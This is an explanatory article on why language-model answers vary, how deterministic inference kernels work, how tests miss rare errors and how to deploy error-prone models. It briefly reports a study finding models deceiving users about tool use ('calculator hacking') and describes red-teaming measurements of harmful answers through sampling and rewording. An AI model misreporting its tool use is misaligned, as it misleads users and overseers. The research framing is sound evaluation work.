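Developers are also losing control over sampling. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Since that model, Anthropic's API has returned an error if a developer sets the temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. The company adds that a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs on prior models". In its current guide for Fable 5.2, Anthropic still tells developers to leave these settings out, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't support a custom temperature or top-p either.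 OpenRouter silently ignores these settings on Opus 4.7, so developers get no error to alert them.

Developers can help keep the input the same by choosing a model name that refers to one version, setting the reasoning effort explicitly, writing their own system prompt and supplying saved documents instead of a live search. They can also store the complete request and response, not just the user's question. None of this keeps the hardware, server software or batch constant, which only the server operator controls.

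### What "unexplained variance" means

In statistics, unexplained variance is the variation that remains after accounting for the factors somebody has recorded. Suppose a provider's old software answers 90% of questions correctly and its new software 60%, and each handles half of the requests. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the total variance is

0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875

The difference between the two versions accounts for 0.15² = 0.0225 of this, or 12%. The provider can explain that part from its records, but a customer who sees the same answers and doesn't know that two versions exist can't explain any of the variation. How much variation is "unexplained" therefore depends on what the observer knows as well as on how the system behaves, and unexplained variation may still have a cause.

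The causes of varying answers fall into three groups:

| Status | Examples |
|---|---|
| Demonstrated | Rounding that depends on the batch; dates and edits in system prompts; updated model names; the faults that Anthropic traced and confirmed |
| Not observable from outside | Which server and chip handled a request; what else was in the batch; unannounced changes to software, such as those that may lie behind the 37 suspected changes |
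| Still unidentified | Whether the compiler fault ever affected Sonnet 4; why some of the changed tokens that Chu and colleagues saw in one reasoning model were too improbable for a near-tie to explain |

A cause can move from one group to another. Customers couldn't see Anthropic's routing fault in August 2025, and it was well documented by the end of September only because the company investigated and published its findings. Even a demonstrated cause may not explain a particular bad answer. Someone who received a false answer from Sonnet 4 on 31 August may have reached the wrong server, but the model could have made the same mistake on the right one.

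### Reproducing a hallucination and confirming a repair

Suppose a customer reports that a company's chatbot invented a refund policy, but a developer sends the same question and gets the correct policy. The customer may still be right. The first answer may have been an unlucky random draw, the search tool may have found a different page, or the request may have gone to a faulty server that the provider has since repaired.

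Repeating a request many times can still miss a rare fault. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests and each attempt is independent, 100 attempts have a 45% chance of missing it. But attempts may not be independent. With sticky routing, a developer connected to a healthy server could repeat the question all day without seeing the fault, while the customer could see it every time.

The same difficulty applies to repairs. A chatbot that invents the policy in 10% of runs has a 12% chance of giving 20 correct answers in a row, so a developer who sees 20 correct answers after rewriting the prompt cannot be sure that the rewrite helped. The provider may also have changed something in the meantime. Anthropic had this problem with Sonnet 4. The company reversed the code behind the compiler fault as a precaution, but it had also fixed the routing and the stray characters on that model in early September,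 so nobody could tell from a drop in complaints whether the compiler fault had ever affected it.

A fairer test is to run the old and new prompts over the same period, in random order, and compare how often each one fails. A change in the service should then affect both about equally. If the errors disappear under the old prompt too, the rewrite probably didn't remove them. A complete record of the original request also lets the developer replay it with the same search results and hidden instructions. If the invented policy reappears nearly every time, the error is persistent, and the developer can look for its cause in the input or the model rather than in a temporary fault.

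## Can a model be made to repeat itself exactly, and at what cost?

A developer can reliably replay a faulty answer only if the server gives the same result however busy it is. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls a system deterministic if, for a given model and deployment, two requests with the same prompt and random-number state always get bit-for-bit identical logits. Server operators can now achieve this under certain conditions. Early methods more than doubled the running time in some tests, while one of the newest adds about 4% to 17%.

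### Fixing the order of addition

Standard kernels often split long sums among cores when a batch is small, which changes the order of addition. A batch-invariant kernel uses the same order for a request at every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations in a language model that involve long sums.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, which requires adding up the squares of those numbers. The batch-invariant version always gives a token's whole list to one core, so some cores sit idle when there are fewer tokens than cores.

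Matrix multiplication loses speed for the same reason. The kernel divides the result into tiles and gives each tile to a core. A result of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, while the Nvidia H100 chips that Gond and colleagues used have 114 cores. A standard kernel would split the sums to occupy the other cores, and for small batches might also switch to hardware instructions that add in a different order. Thinking Machines Lab used one configuration for all sizes and lost about 20% of the speed of Nvidia's standard library. With the same kernels, Gond and colleagues measured a 63% loss at peak speed on one of the multiplications in Llama-3.1-8B.

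Attention is the hardest of the three because it sums over all the earlier tokens, and a server may process those tokens in one pass or several. If a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, a text of 128 tokens fills four blocks. But if the server has already stored results for 80 tokens and handles the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones, so it groups the sums differently. The batch-invariant version stores the new tokens with the earlier ones first, then processes all 128 in the same four blocks.

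Long texts also need to be split among cores. A standard kernel sets the number of pieces based on the cores available, so it might divide 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 one time and into a different number the next. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of each piece instead. With 256 tokens per piece, it always splits a 1,000-token text into three full pieces and one of 232.

### What the early versions cost

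Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short answers with Qwen3-8B on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with standard kernels, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. LMSYS then added a deterministic mode to SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers, and reported that this mode took 34% longer on average.

These modes slow down every request in a batch, including those that don't need determinism. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once in SGLang, which produced 931 tokens per second with standard kernels. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell to about 415 tokens per second, a drop they report as 56%.

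The delay users notice can grow faster than this, because requests start to queue. The deterministic mode raised the median response time from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds at 12 requests per second, and from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds at 18 requests per second.

Better kernels can recover much of the lost speed. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a family of large mixture-of-experts models that use batch-invariant kernels throughout. Their main attention kernel processes each text on a single core, which is efficient until the last round of work, when too few texts remain to fill the cores. A second kernel then spreads each remaining text over several cores, but adds the numbers in the same order as the main one. DeepSeek also replaced Nvidia's multiplication library with its own, which it says matches or beats the usual splitting method in most major cases. It calls the overall overhead minimal,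 but gives no timings with that claim.

### Cheaper ways to get the same result

Few operators can write their own kernels as DeepSeek did. Gond and colleagues avoid most of that work by using a weaker property that most standard kernels already have: a request gets the same result at any position in the batch, as long as the batch's total size and shape stay the same. Their system, LLM-42, generates text quickly and then checks it:

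1. Generate a window of tokens, such as 32, with the fast standard kernels and whatever batch the server has.
2. Run these tokens through the model again in a pass that always has the same shape.
3. If the second pass picks the same tokens, release them to the user.
4. If a token differs, keep the ones before it, take the second pass's token in its place, discard the rest and continue from there.

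The check is much faster than generation because the model can process all the tokens in the window at once. The check also replaces the intermediate results stored during step 1, which could otherwise carry rounding differences into later tokens. Every check produces at least one final token, so the process always moves forward.

Larger windows make the check more efficient per token but waste more work after a mismatch. LLM-42 regenerated 6.8% of tokens with windows of 32 and 46.4% with windows of 256, so it uses small windows and checks several requests together. Requests that don't need determinism skip the check. In the test with 11 requests, throughput was 911 tokens per second, 2% below the standard speed.

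Other systems keep the shape constant from the start, so they have nothing to roll back. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processes each prompt alone, then generates text in batches that always have 256 places, filling any empty places with dummy entries. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of the batch-invariant mode in vLLM, another open-source server program. The method suits busy servers, but with only one active request it was slower than the batch-invariant mode when batches had more than 64 places.

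*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) fixes the batch's size and shape while still processing several prompts at once. In the main version, four requests might always occupy four rows of 192 tokens, with padding in the unused space. The other three prompts in a prompt's batch can change in content and length, but the kernels always process the same shape. With batches of four in vLLM, this added 5.4% to 6.9% to the total time, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled it. Padding can add more time when prompts differ greatly in length, and it added 43.5% in one code-editing test on different software. BlockLock does not guarantee matching results if the operator changes the batch size.

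Detent, from November 2026, changes less of the server than any of these. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *DETENT* that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. The variation comes from the server software, which selects a kernel and divides the work according to the batch. Existing deterministic modes prevent this by using one conservative kernel for each operation. Detent instead traces every way the batch can affect these choices and finds the smallest set of values that must be fixed to block them all. For Llama-3.1-70B on four GPUs, it needed to fix only six. It then tests which settings are fastest for the operator's usual traffic and keeps them constant while the server runs.

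In tests with Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, Detent's average time per output token was 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time, depending on the workload. The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times the standard time. The largest ratios came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing, so they exaggerate the difference in ordinary use. In two comparisons where each system ran within its own capacity, these modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent.

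Detent was also faster than LLM-42 at answering live requests, even when only 2% of LLM-42's requests needed determinism. LLM-42 was slightly faster at processing long documents in bulk when no more than 20% of its requests needed determinism. Detent's main weakness is that its speed depends on predictable traffic. On one model, processing long documents took up to 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for chat as with settings tuned for those documents. An operator must also supply batch-invariant kernels and describe the server's selection rules in a special language. Even so, a slowdown of 4% to 17% is no longer a strong argument against offering deterministic output.

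### What the guarantee depends on

Zhao and colleagues promise identical output only when the model weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and number of GPUs sharing the model all stay the same. Detent also requires the same tuned values. A new chip or kernel version can change the arithmetic, so a request replayed after an upgrade may get a different answer.

A deterministic mode can fail even when all these conditions hold. Qin and colleagues tested two configurations each of vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four gave matching logits in every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, all four failed in every type of test. One vLLM configuration matched in 193 of 296 comparisons between batches, and in none of the 90 comparisons where the server divided the prompt differently. Most such mismatches probably wouldn't change a token, but they break the guarantee.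 Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, has a computer-checked proof covering its kernels, scheduling and reuse of stored results. Vosti matched in all 5,488 comparisons but was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

Qi and colleagues got different texts from Qwen3-8B on an H100 even when they sent the same prompt repeatedly without batching, one request at a time. At the 280th step, one logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest change bf16 can represent at that size, and this reversed the order of two candidate tokens. The variation disappeared when they switched off the default attention kernel. They did not establish what varied inside the kernel, but the result appears to be an exception to Thinking Machines Lab's argument that a model's kernels normally add numbers in a fixed order. Operators should therefore check that a request repeats when it runs alone before they try to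 control the batch.

Software updates can also undo the guarantee, especially now that AI agents write kernels. In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) confirmed that 19 of 83 published kernels written by AI agents were not batch-invariant. Developers usually test such kernels only for speed and approximate correctness. When Bao and colleagues also required batch invariance, the share of new kernels that passed rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept 91.8% of their speed advantage.

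### Repeating a random draw

Output can be deterministic even with sampling. A sampled answer depends on the logits and the random numbers, so it will repeat if both stay the same. Batch-invariant kernels keep the logits the same when the batch changes. The server must also tie the random numbers to the request, because a request that draws from a shared series would get different numbers whenever the other requests changed.

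SGLang does this by calculating the random numbers from the request's seed. It turns each one, u, into "Gumbel noise",

g = −ln(−ln u)

and adds it to a token's logit. The token with the highest total wins. Over many seeds, this selects each token exactly as often as the softmax probabilities require.

In the invented Nobel example, "Haruki" has a logit of 2, "Jon" has 1 and "Annie" has 0. If a seed gives them the random numbers 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the noise is −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37. The totals are 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, so the model picks "Jon". This seed gives "Jon" every time, but about two-thirds of all seeds give "Haruki".

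Xin and colleagues sampled 512 answers from each of three models at a temperature of 1, then replayed them in different batches, and every answer matched bit for bit. In their tests, SGLang's own deterministic mode repeated its seeded answers when every request in the batch used ordinary temperature sampling, but the answers changed whenever another request used greedy decoding or top-p.

### What exact repetition is useful for

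Exact repetition makes faults easier to isolate. Gond and colleagues mention bugs that appear only with particular batches, which a developer might otherwise never reproduce. DeepSeek made training deterministic as well so that its engineers could reproduce a sudden jump in the training error and look for the numerical cause.

Exact repeatability also removes a source of confusion from evaluations. Xin and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the 1,319 problems in GSM8K at three levels of server load, with greedy decoding. With standard settings, the text changed for 790 problems and the final answer changed for 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. SGLang's deterministic mode produced no changes on either model. A developer who compares two prompts on a standard server could therefore see dozens of answers change because of server load rather than the prompts.

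Auditors could use exact repetition to check a company's records. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, so an auditor has to verify that the claimed inputs produce the claimed outputs. Hatta mainly discusses rebuilding a whole model from its training data, which is much harder than replaying one answer. Anyone with the same model, hardware and settings can replay an answer by rerunning the request, then compare the result with the company's record. A match would be good evidence that the model gave the recorded answer, but not that the answer was justified.

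In reinforcement learning, one program typically generates answers and another uses the probabilities of their tokens to update the model. If the two programs round differently, the updates rely on slightly wrong probabilities. Xin and colleagues trained a small reasoning model with standard kernels, and its average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500. The model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. When both programs used Detent's kernels and settings, their probabilities matched exactly and the reward rose to 0.843. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar collapse and found that either matching kernels or a statistical correction for the mismatch could prevent it.

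### The objection that one answer hides the others

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that deterministic inference is the wrong goal for language models. A model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and a single repeatable answer hides the rest. They report that models can look perfectly reliable on standard prompts but fail on paraphrases, and that some dangerous answers appear only when a tester draws many samples. They also warn that a prompt that defeats a deterministic system's safeguards once will defeat them every time.

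They prefer what they call distributional reproducibility, in which each kind of answer keeps the same frequency even though individual answers vary. But they accept that bit-for-bit repetition is very valuable for debugging, regression tests and some audits.

Most of this is a good argument against testing a model with one greedy answer per prompt, but not against batch-invariant kernels. A tester can use many seeds and replay each one. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a request in one of every 200 samples. Greedy decoding would probably never show it. A test with 1,000 seeds has a 99.3% chance of finding it, and the developer can then reproduce every harmful answer exactly. Without deterministic serving, the test would find the problem just as often, but the developer might be unable to replay the examples.

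The warning about safeguards applies mainly to systems that use greedy decoding or the same seed for every request. An operator can instead give each request a new seed and record it, which keeps the outputs varied and still allows a replay. New seeds offer only limited protection, since an attacker can keep trying until one works.

Seeds are less useful for comparing two versions of a model, because the same seed can produce a different answer after any update. A developer has to compare how often each version fails over many samples, which is the kind of stability Joshi and colleagues recommend. The main practical danger is that a team with a deterministic server will test one seed, get the same good result every time and stop testing.

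### What repeatability does for truthfulness

Exact repetition does not make a model more truthful. Qin and colleagues note that a system can meet their definition while producing the wrong logits or tokens, because the definition only compares runs with each other. When two answers are almost tied, the fixed order of addition determines which one the model gives, regardless of which is true.

On GSM8K, Qwen3-30B-A3B answered 93.7% to 94.0% of the problems correctly with standard settings, 93.6% in SGLang's deterministic mode and 93.5% to 94.2% with Detent. Xin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between Detent and the deterministic mode. Determinism stopped the answers from changing with server load, but the model still got about 6% of the problems wrong.

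When a model assigns nearly equal probability to different answers, its output can vary between runs even at temperature zero. Determinism removes this small warning sign of uncertainty. Consistency checks still work, but each sample needs a different seed.

Exact repetition helps truthfulness indirectly. A developer who can replay a false answer can change one thing at a time, such as a retrieved document or a line of the prompt, and see which change removes the error. But a change that corrects one replayed answer may only have reversed a close choice between two tokens, so the developer should also test it with other seeds and other wordings of the question.

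## Why do tests miss rare errors that users will meet?

Developers can replay and correct a false answer only after someone finds it. Rare failures may not appear in any test before release, and even a perfect score only loosely limits how common they could be.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a model answers 3,000 independent test questions without an error. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 1 in 1,000. The test therefore can't rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. For any large number n of tests without an error, the upper limit is about

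p = 3/n

because ln 0.05 is close to −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and apply it to side effects that nobody in a drug trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases does not show that a treatment is free of the effect. The limit isn't an estimate of the risk either. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

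If a model answers 3,000 test questions without an error, the upper limit on its error rate is still about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. A single error among those answers would raise the limit to about 1 in 630. At ten million requests a day, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 10,000 errors daily. To lower the limit to one error a day, a developer would need 30 million tests without a failure.

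If an error has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 attempts is

1 − 0.9999^10000 ≈ 63%

If an error occurs in 1 of every 10,000 attempts on average, 37% of tests with 10,000 attempts would miss it. A developer would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. Measuring the error rate takes many more. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of a tenth of that rate, requires about ten million samples.

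### When test questions differ from real ones

These calculations assume that the test questions are independent and come from the same mix as users' requests. Suppose the 3,000 questions are really 300 questions in ten wordings each. If all ten wordings of a question always succeed or fail together, the test gives only as much information as 300 independent questions, and the upper limit rises to 1 in 100. In practice some wordings would give different results, so the limit would be somewhere in between.

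A change in the mix of users can cause more errors. If a company tests a chatbot only in English and 2% of its requests later arrive in Welsh, the chatbot could have a perfect test score and still get every Welsh request wrong. Those mistakes alone would make the error rate 1 in 50.

Reusing real conversations is one way to get a realistic mix. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations from an earlier OpenAI model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, such as deceiving users about the use of a tool, with the rates after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

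The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers found that the simulated software differed from the live service, and that without this difference their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A change in the mix of conversations was not the main reason for the gap. Even with the right questions, a test can therefore miss errors if its software differs from the software people use.

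The mix of conversations did matter when the researchers replaced recent ones with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024: the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is a fairly small loss of accuracy for outsiders who can't see a company's records, but the comparison covers only ordinary chat.

Even a perfect simulation is limited by its size. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%.

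### Prompts that fail only occasionally

Suppose two models each take a test of 1,000 questions. The first always fails one particular question and never fails the rest. The second has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each question. Both have an average error rate of 1 in 1,000. If the tester draws one answer per question, the first model's error will always appear, but the second model has a 37% chance of a perfect score. If each model makes one error, the tester can't tell them apart without asking the failed questions again.

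The most efficient way to estimate the average error rate is to use a new question for each sample. But a tester who wants to know which questions are risky must ask many questions several times each.

Angell and colleagues show how much a test can miss if it checks only one answer per request. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with a phishing email, and counted the requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

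| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column, but not in the second.

Testing only one wording of a request, even repeatedly, can also miss errors. The researchers had another model rewrite the requests in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite. A tester could have sampled the original thousands of times without learning that another wording would often produce a harmful answer.

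Wrong answers to maths problems can be similarly concentrated. Kim and colleagues turned school maths problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, each with about 100,000 versions. They took a majority vote over several answers to each version, which removes most errors that vary between answers, and examined the errors that remained. In one template, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, run at low reasoning effort, occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. In another, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's errors involved an area of 35, and the model repeatedly miscalculated 35 × 43.

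These errors are rare across the template but persistent for users who have those numbers. A test with a few dozen versions of the template could easily miss them.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. They first measure each prompt's failure probability, which can be above zero even if the prompt has never produced a failure. They then look at how the largest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases.

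Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for many distributions

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−d)

when n is large, where C and d are constants. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. The researchers estimate the constants from the ten highest failure probabilities in the test.

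In the following invented example, a developer has tested 1,000 prompts. The first two rows are measured and the others are forecasts.

| One prompt in | −ln Q | Failure probability Q |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |

Each value of −ln Q is 0.75 times the one above it. No tested prompt fails much more often than once in 1,000 attempts, but among 100,000 prompts the developer should expect one that fails about once in 50.

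The risk can also be high without any such prompt. If users send prompts with failure probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)...(1 − p_n)

With 100,000 prompts that each fail once in 100,000 attempts, this is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. They forecast the worst of up to 90,000 prompts from as few as 100. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

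The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some of the forecasts must have been very poor. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, because the researchers usually measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence. When they ran a smaller, more realistic test that sampled complete answers and looked for a key word, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5.

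The method assumes that future prompts come from the same mix as the test prompts. It therefore corrects for the small size of a test, but not for a new group of users or for attackers who change their approach.

### Making rare errors common

Forecasting requires good estimates of small failure probabilities, which are expensive to get by ordinary sampling. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing answers from an altered model that fails more often, then correcting for the alteration. If p(x) is the original model's probability of answer x and q(x) is the altered model's, the estimated failure probability from k answers is

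(1/k) × sum_i h(x_i) × p(x_i)/q(x_i)

where h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model gives one particular bad answer with probability 1 in 10,000, and the altered model gives it half the time. Each bad answer from the altered model gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 of 500 answers from the altered model will be bad, so the estimated probability is 250 × 0.0002/500, or 1 in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no bad ones.

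Angell and colleagues create the altered model by adding a vector to the original model's internal states, which makes harmful answers more likely. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. The altered model must also be able to produce every kind of failure the original can. If it rarely produces one kind, a small sample may miss that kind and the estimate will probably be too low.

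Kim and colleagues instead test more of the questions that are likely to cause errors. Their program starts with random versions of a maths problem, finds some that cause errors, and then draws similar versions more often over ten rounds. It weights the results to correct for this oversampling. In the best case, this reached a given precision with 156 times fewer questions than random selection. The reduction was usually much smaller, often between two and ten times, and almost disappeared when errors were spread widely over the versions.

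A related approach divides a rare event into more likely steps, such as a 1-in-10,000 event into four steps that each have a 1-in-10 probability. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this to estimate how often prompts cause excessively long answers. They need only the models' answers, so they can test commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they generate the prompts from a mathematical formula rather than from real use, and a different formula can give a very different probability. They say their figures are suitable for comparing models, not for predicting how often users will see the problem.

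### Which estimate is best?

An estimate of zero is a particular problem for rare errors. Some common scoring formulas give it an infinite penalty, which makes methods that sometimes return zero impossible to compare with others. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the penalty is

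integral from q to p of (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and α controls the penalty for estimates that are too low. If ε is negligible, the penalty for a tenfold underestimate equals that for a tenfold overestimate when α is 1.5, and is about 4.8 times as large when α is 2.

This choice changed which method scored best. With α at 1.5, the researchers' own method scored best on two of three models and tied on the third. With α at 2, an older method scored best because it tends to overestimate. A hospital might reasonably prefer the older method, while a company that has to investigate every predicted problem might not. The experiments used tiny models with one to four layers and estimated the chance that a single token would be the most probable one, so they don't show which method works best for full answers from current models.

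### How far these methods apply to factual errors

Most of this research concerns harmful outputs, but the basic idea applies equally well to false statements, since a sampled answer to a factual question also has some probability of being wrong. Forecasts of factual errors also depend on the mix of questions staying stable, and the news may change that mix even if the users stay the same.

Extrapolating from the worst prompts in a test is less useful for factual errors than for harmful requests. After safety training, a model only rarely complies with most harmful requests, so the largest failure probability can still rise as more prompts are tested. On factual questions, even a moderately large test is likely to include some that the model gets wrong every time. The largest failure probability is then already close to 100%, and the developer needs to know how many such questions users will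 ask.

Importance sampling has a different difficulty, because an altered model that invents more facts may not invent the same ones as the original. Angell and colleagues tested the method on hallucination with two small models and 20 leading questions. It was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling for the same number of answers. However, hallucinations were fairly common on these questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about very rare ones.

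A program also has to recognise the errors. A judge can often identify a harmful answer by reading it, but a wrong date looks like a right one, so checking it requires a reference answer. The maths problems don't have this difficulty because a computer can calculate the correct answer to every version.

### Rare errors can be the most serious ones

An error rate counts a slightly wrong date and an invented court case equally. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, gave 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models and had other language models score each answer from 0 to 4. A correct answer scores 0, a wrong year for a major event scores 2, and an answer built around a false central claim scores 3. A score of 4 means the model confidently invented much of the answer.

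Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-Small-24B had almost the same error rate, 55.8% and 56.4%. But 371 of Gemma's 5,323 errors (7.0%) scored 3 or more, compared with 41 of Mistral's 5,435 (0.8%). On an earlier set of 4,000 questions, Gemma made fewer errors than Mistral overall but about 18 times as many severe ones. Someone choosing by error rate alone would have picked Gemma, despite its larger number of severe errors.

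The exact ratios are unreliable. In a pilot check of 100 answers, a human expert agreed with only about 22% of the judges' scores of 3 or more. Two judges were supposed to score each answer, but the second often failed on answers from smaller models, so some of those scores may be more extreme because they came from only one judge. These problems could exaggerate the difference between Gemma and Mistral.

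Wang summarises severity with a slope, b, borrowed from the study of earthquakes. It measures how quickly the number of errors falls as severity rises, so a low b should mean relatively many severe errors. In the paper's main example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both have an error rate of 58.6%, but DeepSeek has a b of 0.66 and Ministral 1.12. Yet both made about 4,260 errors per million questions with a severity score of 3 or more, and Ministral made more errors than DeepSeek with a score of 2.5 or more. The slope is probably misleading here because the fitting procedure can start at a different severity for each model, and the counts are easier to interpret.

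Measuring the rate of severe errors also requires larger tests. At the rates in the full study, Gemma would make about 19 severe errors on a 500-question test and Mistral would make two, which is too few to estimate Mistral's rate with any precision.

### When most warnings are false

A low error rate can also cause trouble when people use a model to find something rare. Suppose a company searches a million records for an event that appears in 100 of them. The model finds all 100 but wrongly flags 1% of the other records.

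| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Records with the event** | 100 | 0 |
| **Records without it** | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Of the 10,099 flags, 9,999 are false, or just over 99%. In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, Kucharski describes a similar case, in which a model with a 1% error rate looks for an event that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in a day's news. In that case, ten out of eleven alerts are false. Kucharski points out that having to check every alert may take up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

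An ordinary test can easily hide this problem. If the company tests the model on 100 records with the event and 100 without it, the model will produce about 100 correct flags and one false one. About 99% of its flags will be correct in the test, compared with about 1% in use, although the model and its error rate are the same.

A second, independent check that also wrongly flags 1% of records would cut the false flags from 9,999 to about 100, so roughly half of the remaining flags would be correct. As with agreement between models, the benefit is smaller if both checks tend to make the same mistakes.

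Automated judges can also miscount rare errors. If a model gives one false answer in 10,000 and a judge wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers, more than 99% of the answers it rejects will be correct. A developer who relied on this judge would estimate an error rate of about 1 in 100, which is about 100 times the true rate.

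## How can people deploy a model whose errors cannot all be removed?

No practical test can rule out rare errors, and consistency controls leave persistent ones in place. Anyone who deploys a language model therefore has to plan for some wrong answers. In *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, Cook suggests judging each task by how much harm an error would do and how much effort it takes to check an answer.

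Image generation suits a model that makes errors, because a bad picture usually does little harm and people can reject it at a glance. With code, the risk depends more on who is using the model and for what. An experienced programmer can fairly easily check code that they could have written themselves, but a non-programmer who generates code for a safety-critical system risks serious errors and has no good way to find them. Factual answers often take a lot of work to check because the errors are plausible. In Cook's example, a model asked for the capital of Illinois might answer Chicago, but not Seattle.

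### When to automate, review or do without a model

Let e be the chance that an answer is wrong, L the cost of an error that nobody corrects, V the cost of checking one answer, and d the share of errors that the check catches. The average cost per answer is then

without a check: e × L

with a check: V + e × (1 − d) × L

Checking is worthwhile if V is less than e × d × L. The third option is to have a person do the work without the model. The table uses invented costs, an error rate of 2% and a check that catches 90% of errors. The last column includes the cost of the person's own mistakes.

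| Task | Cost of an error | Cost of a check | Model, no check | Model with check | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising an internal meeting | $10 | $2 | **$0.20** | $2.02 | $15 |
| Answering a refund request | $500 | $2 | $10 | **$3** | $15 |
| Setting a drug dose | $100,000 | $50 | $2,000 | $250 | **$100** |

The company should automate the summaries, review the refund answers and leave the drug doses to a person, even though the model is equally accurate at all three. A check that caught 99% of errors for the same $50 could change the decision about drug doses, because the model with that check would cost $70 per dose.

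These averages don't show who the errors harm. A company that skips a check keeps the savings, while its customers may bear most of the losses from errors. The company may then automate a task that would fail the test if the test included everyone's losses.

### Fabricated citations in court filings

A lawyer can usually check in a few minutes whether a cited case exists, and a false citation can do serious damage, so this check is almost always worthwhile. Many people still skip it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early example, two lawyers filed a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented, and in June 2023 a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty.

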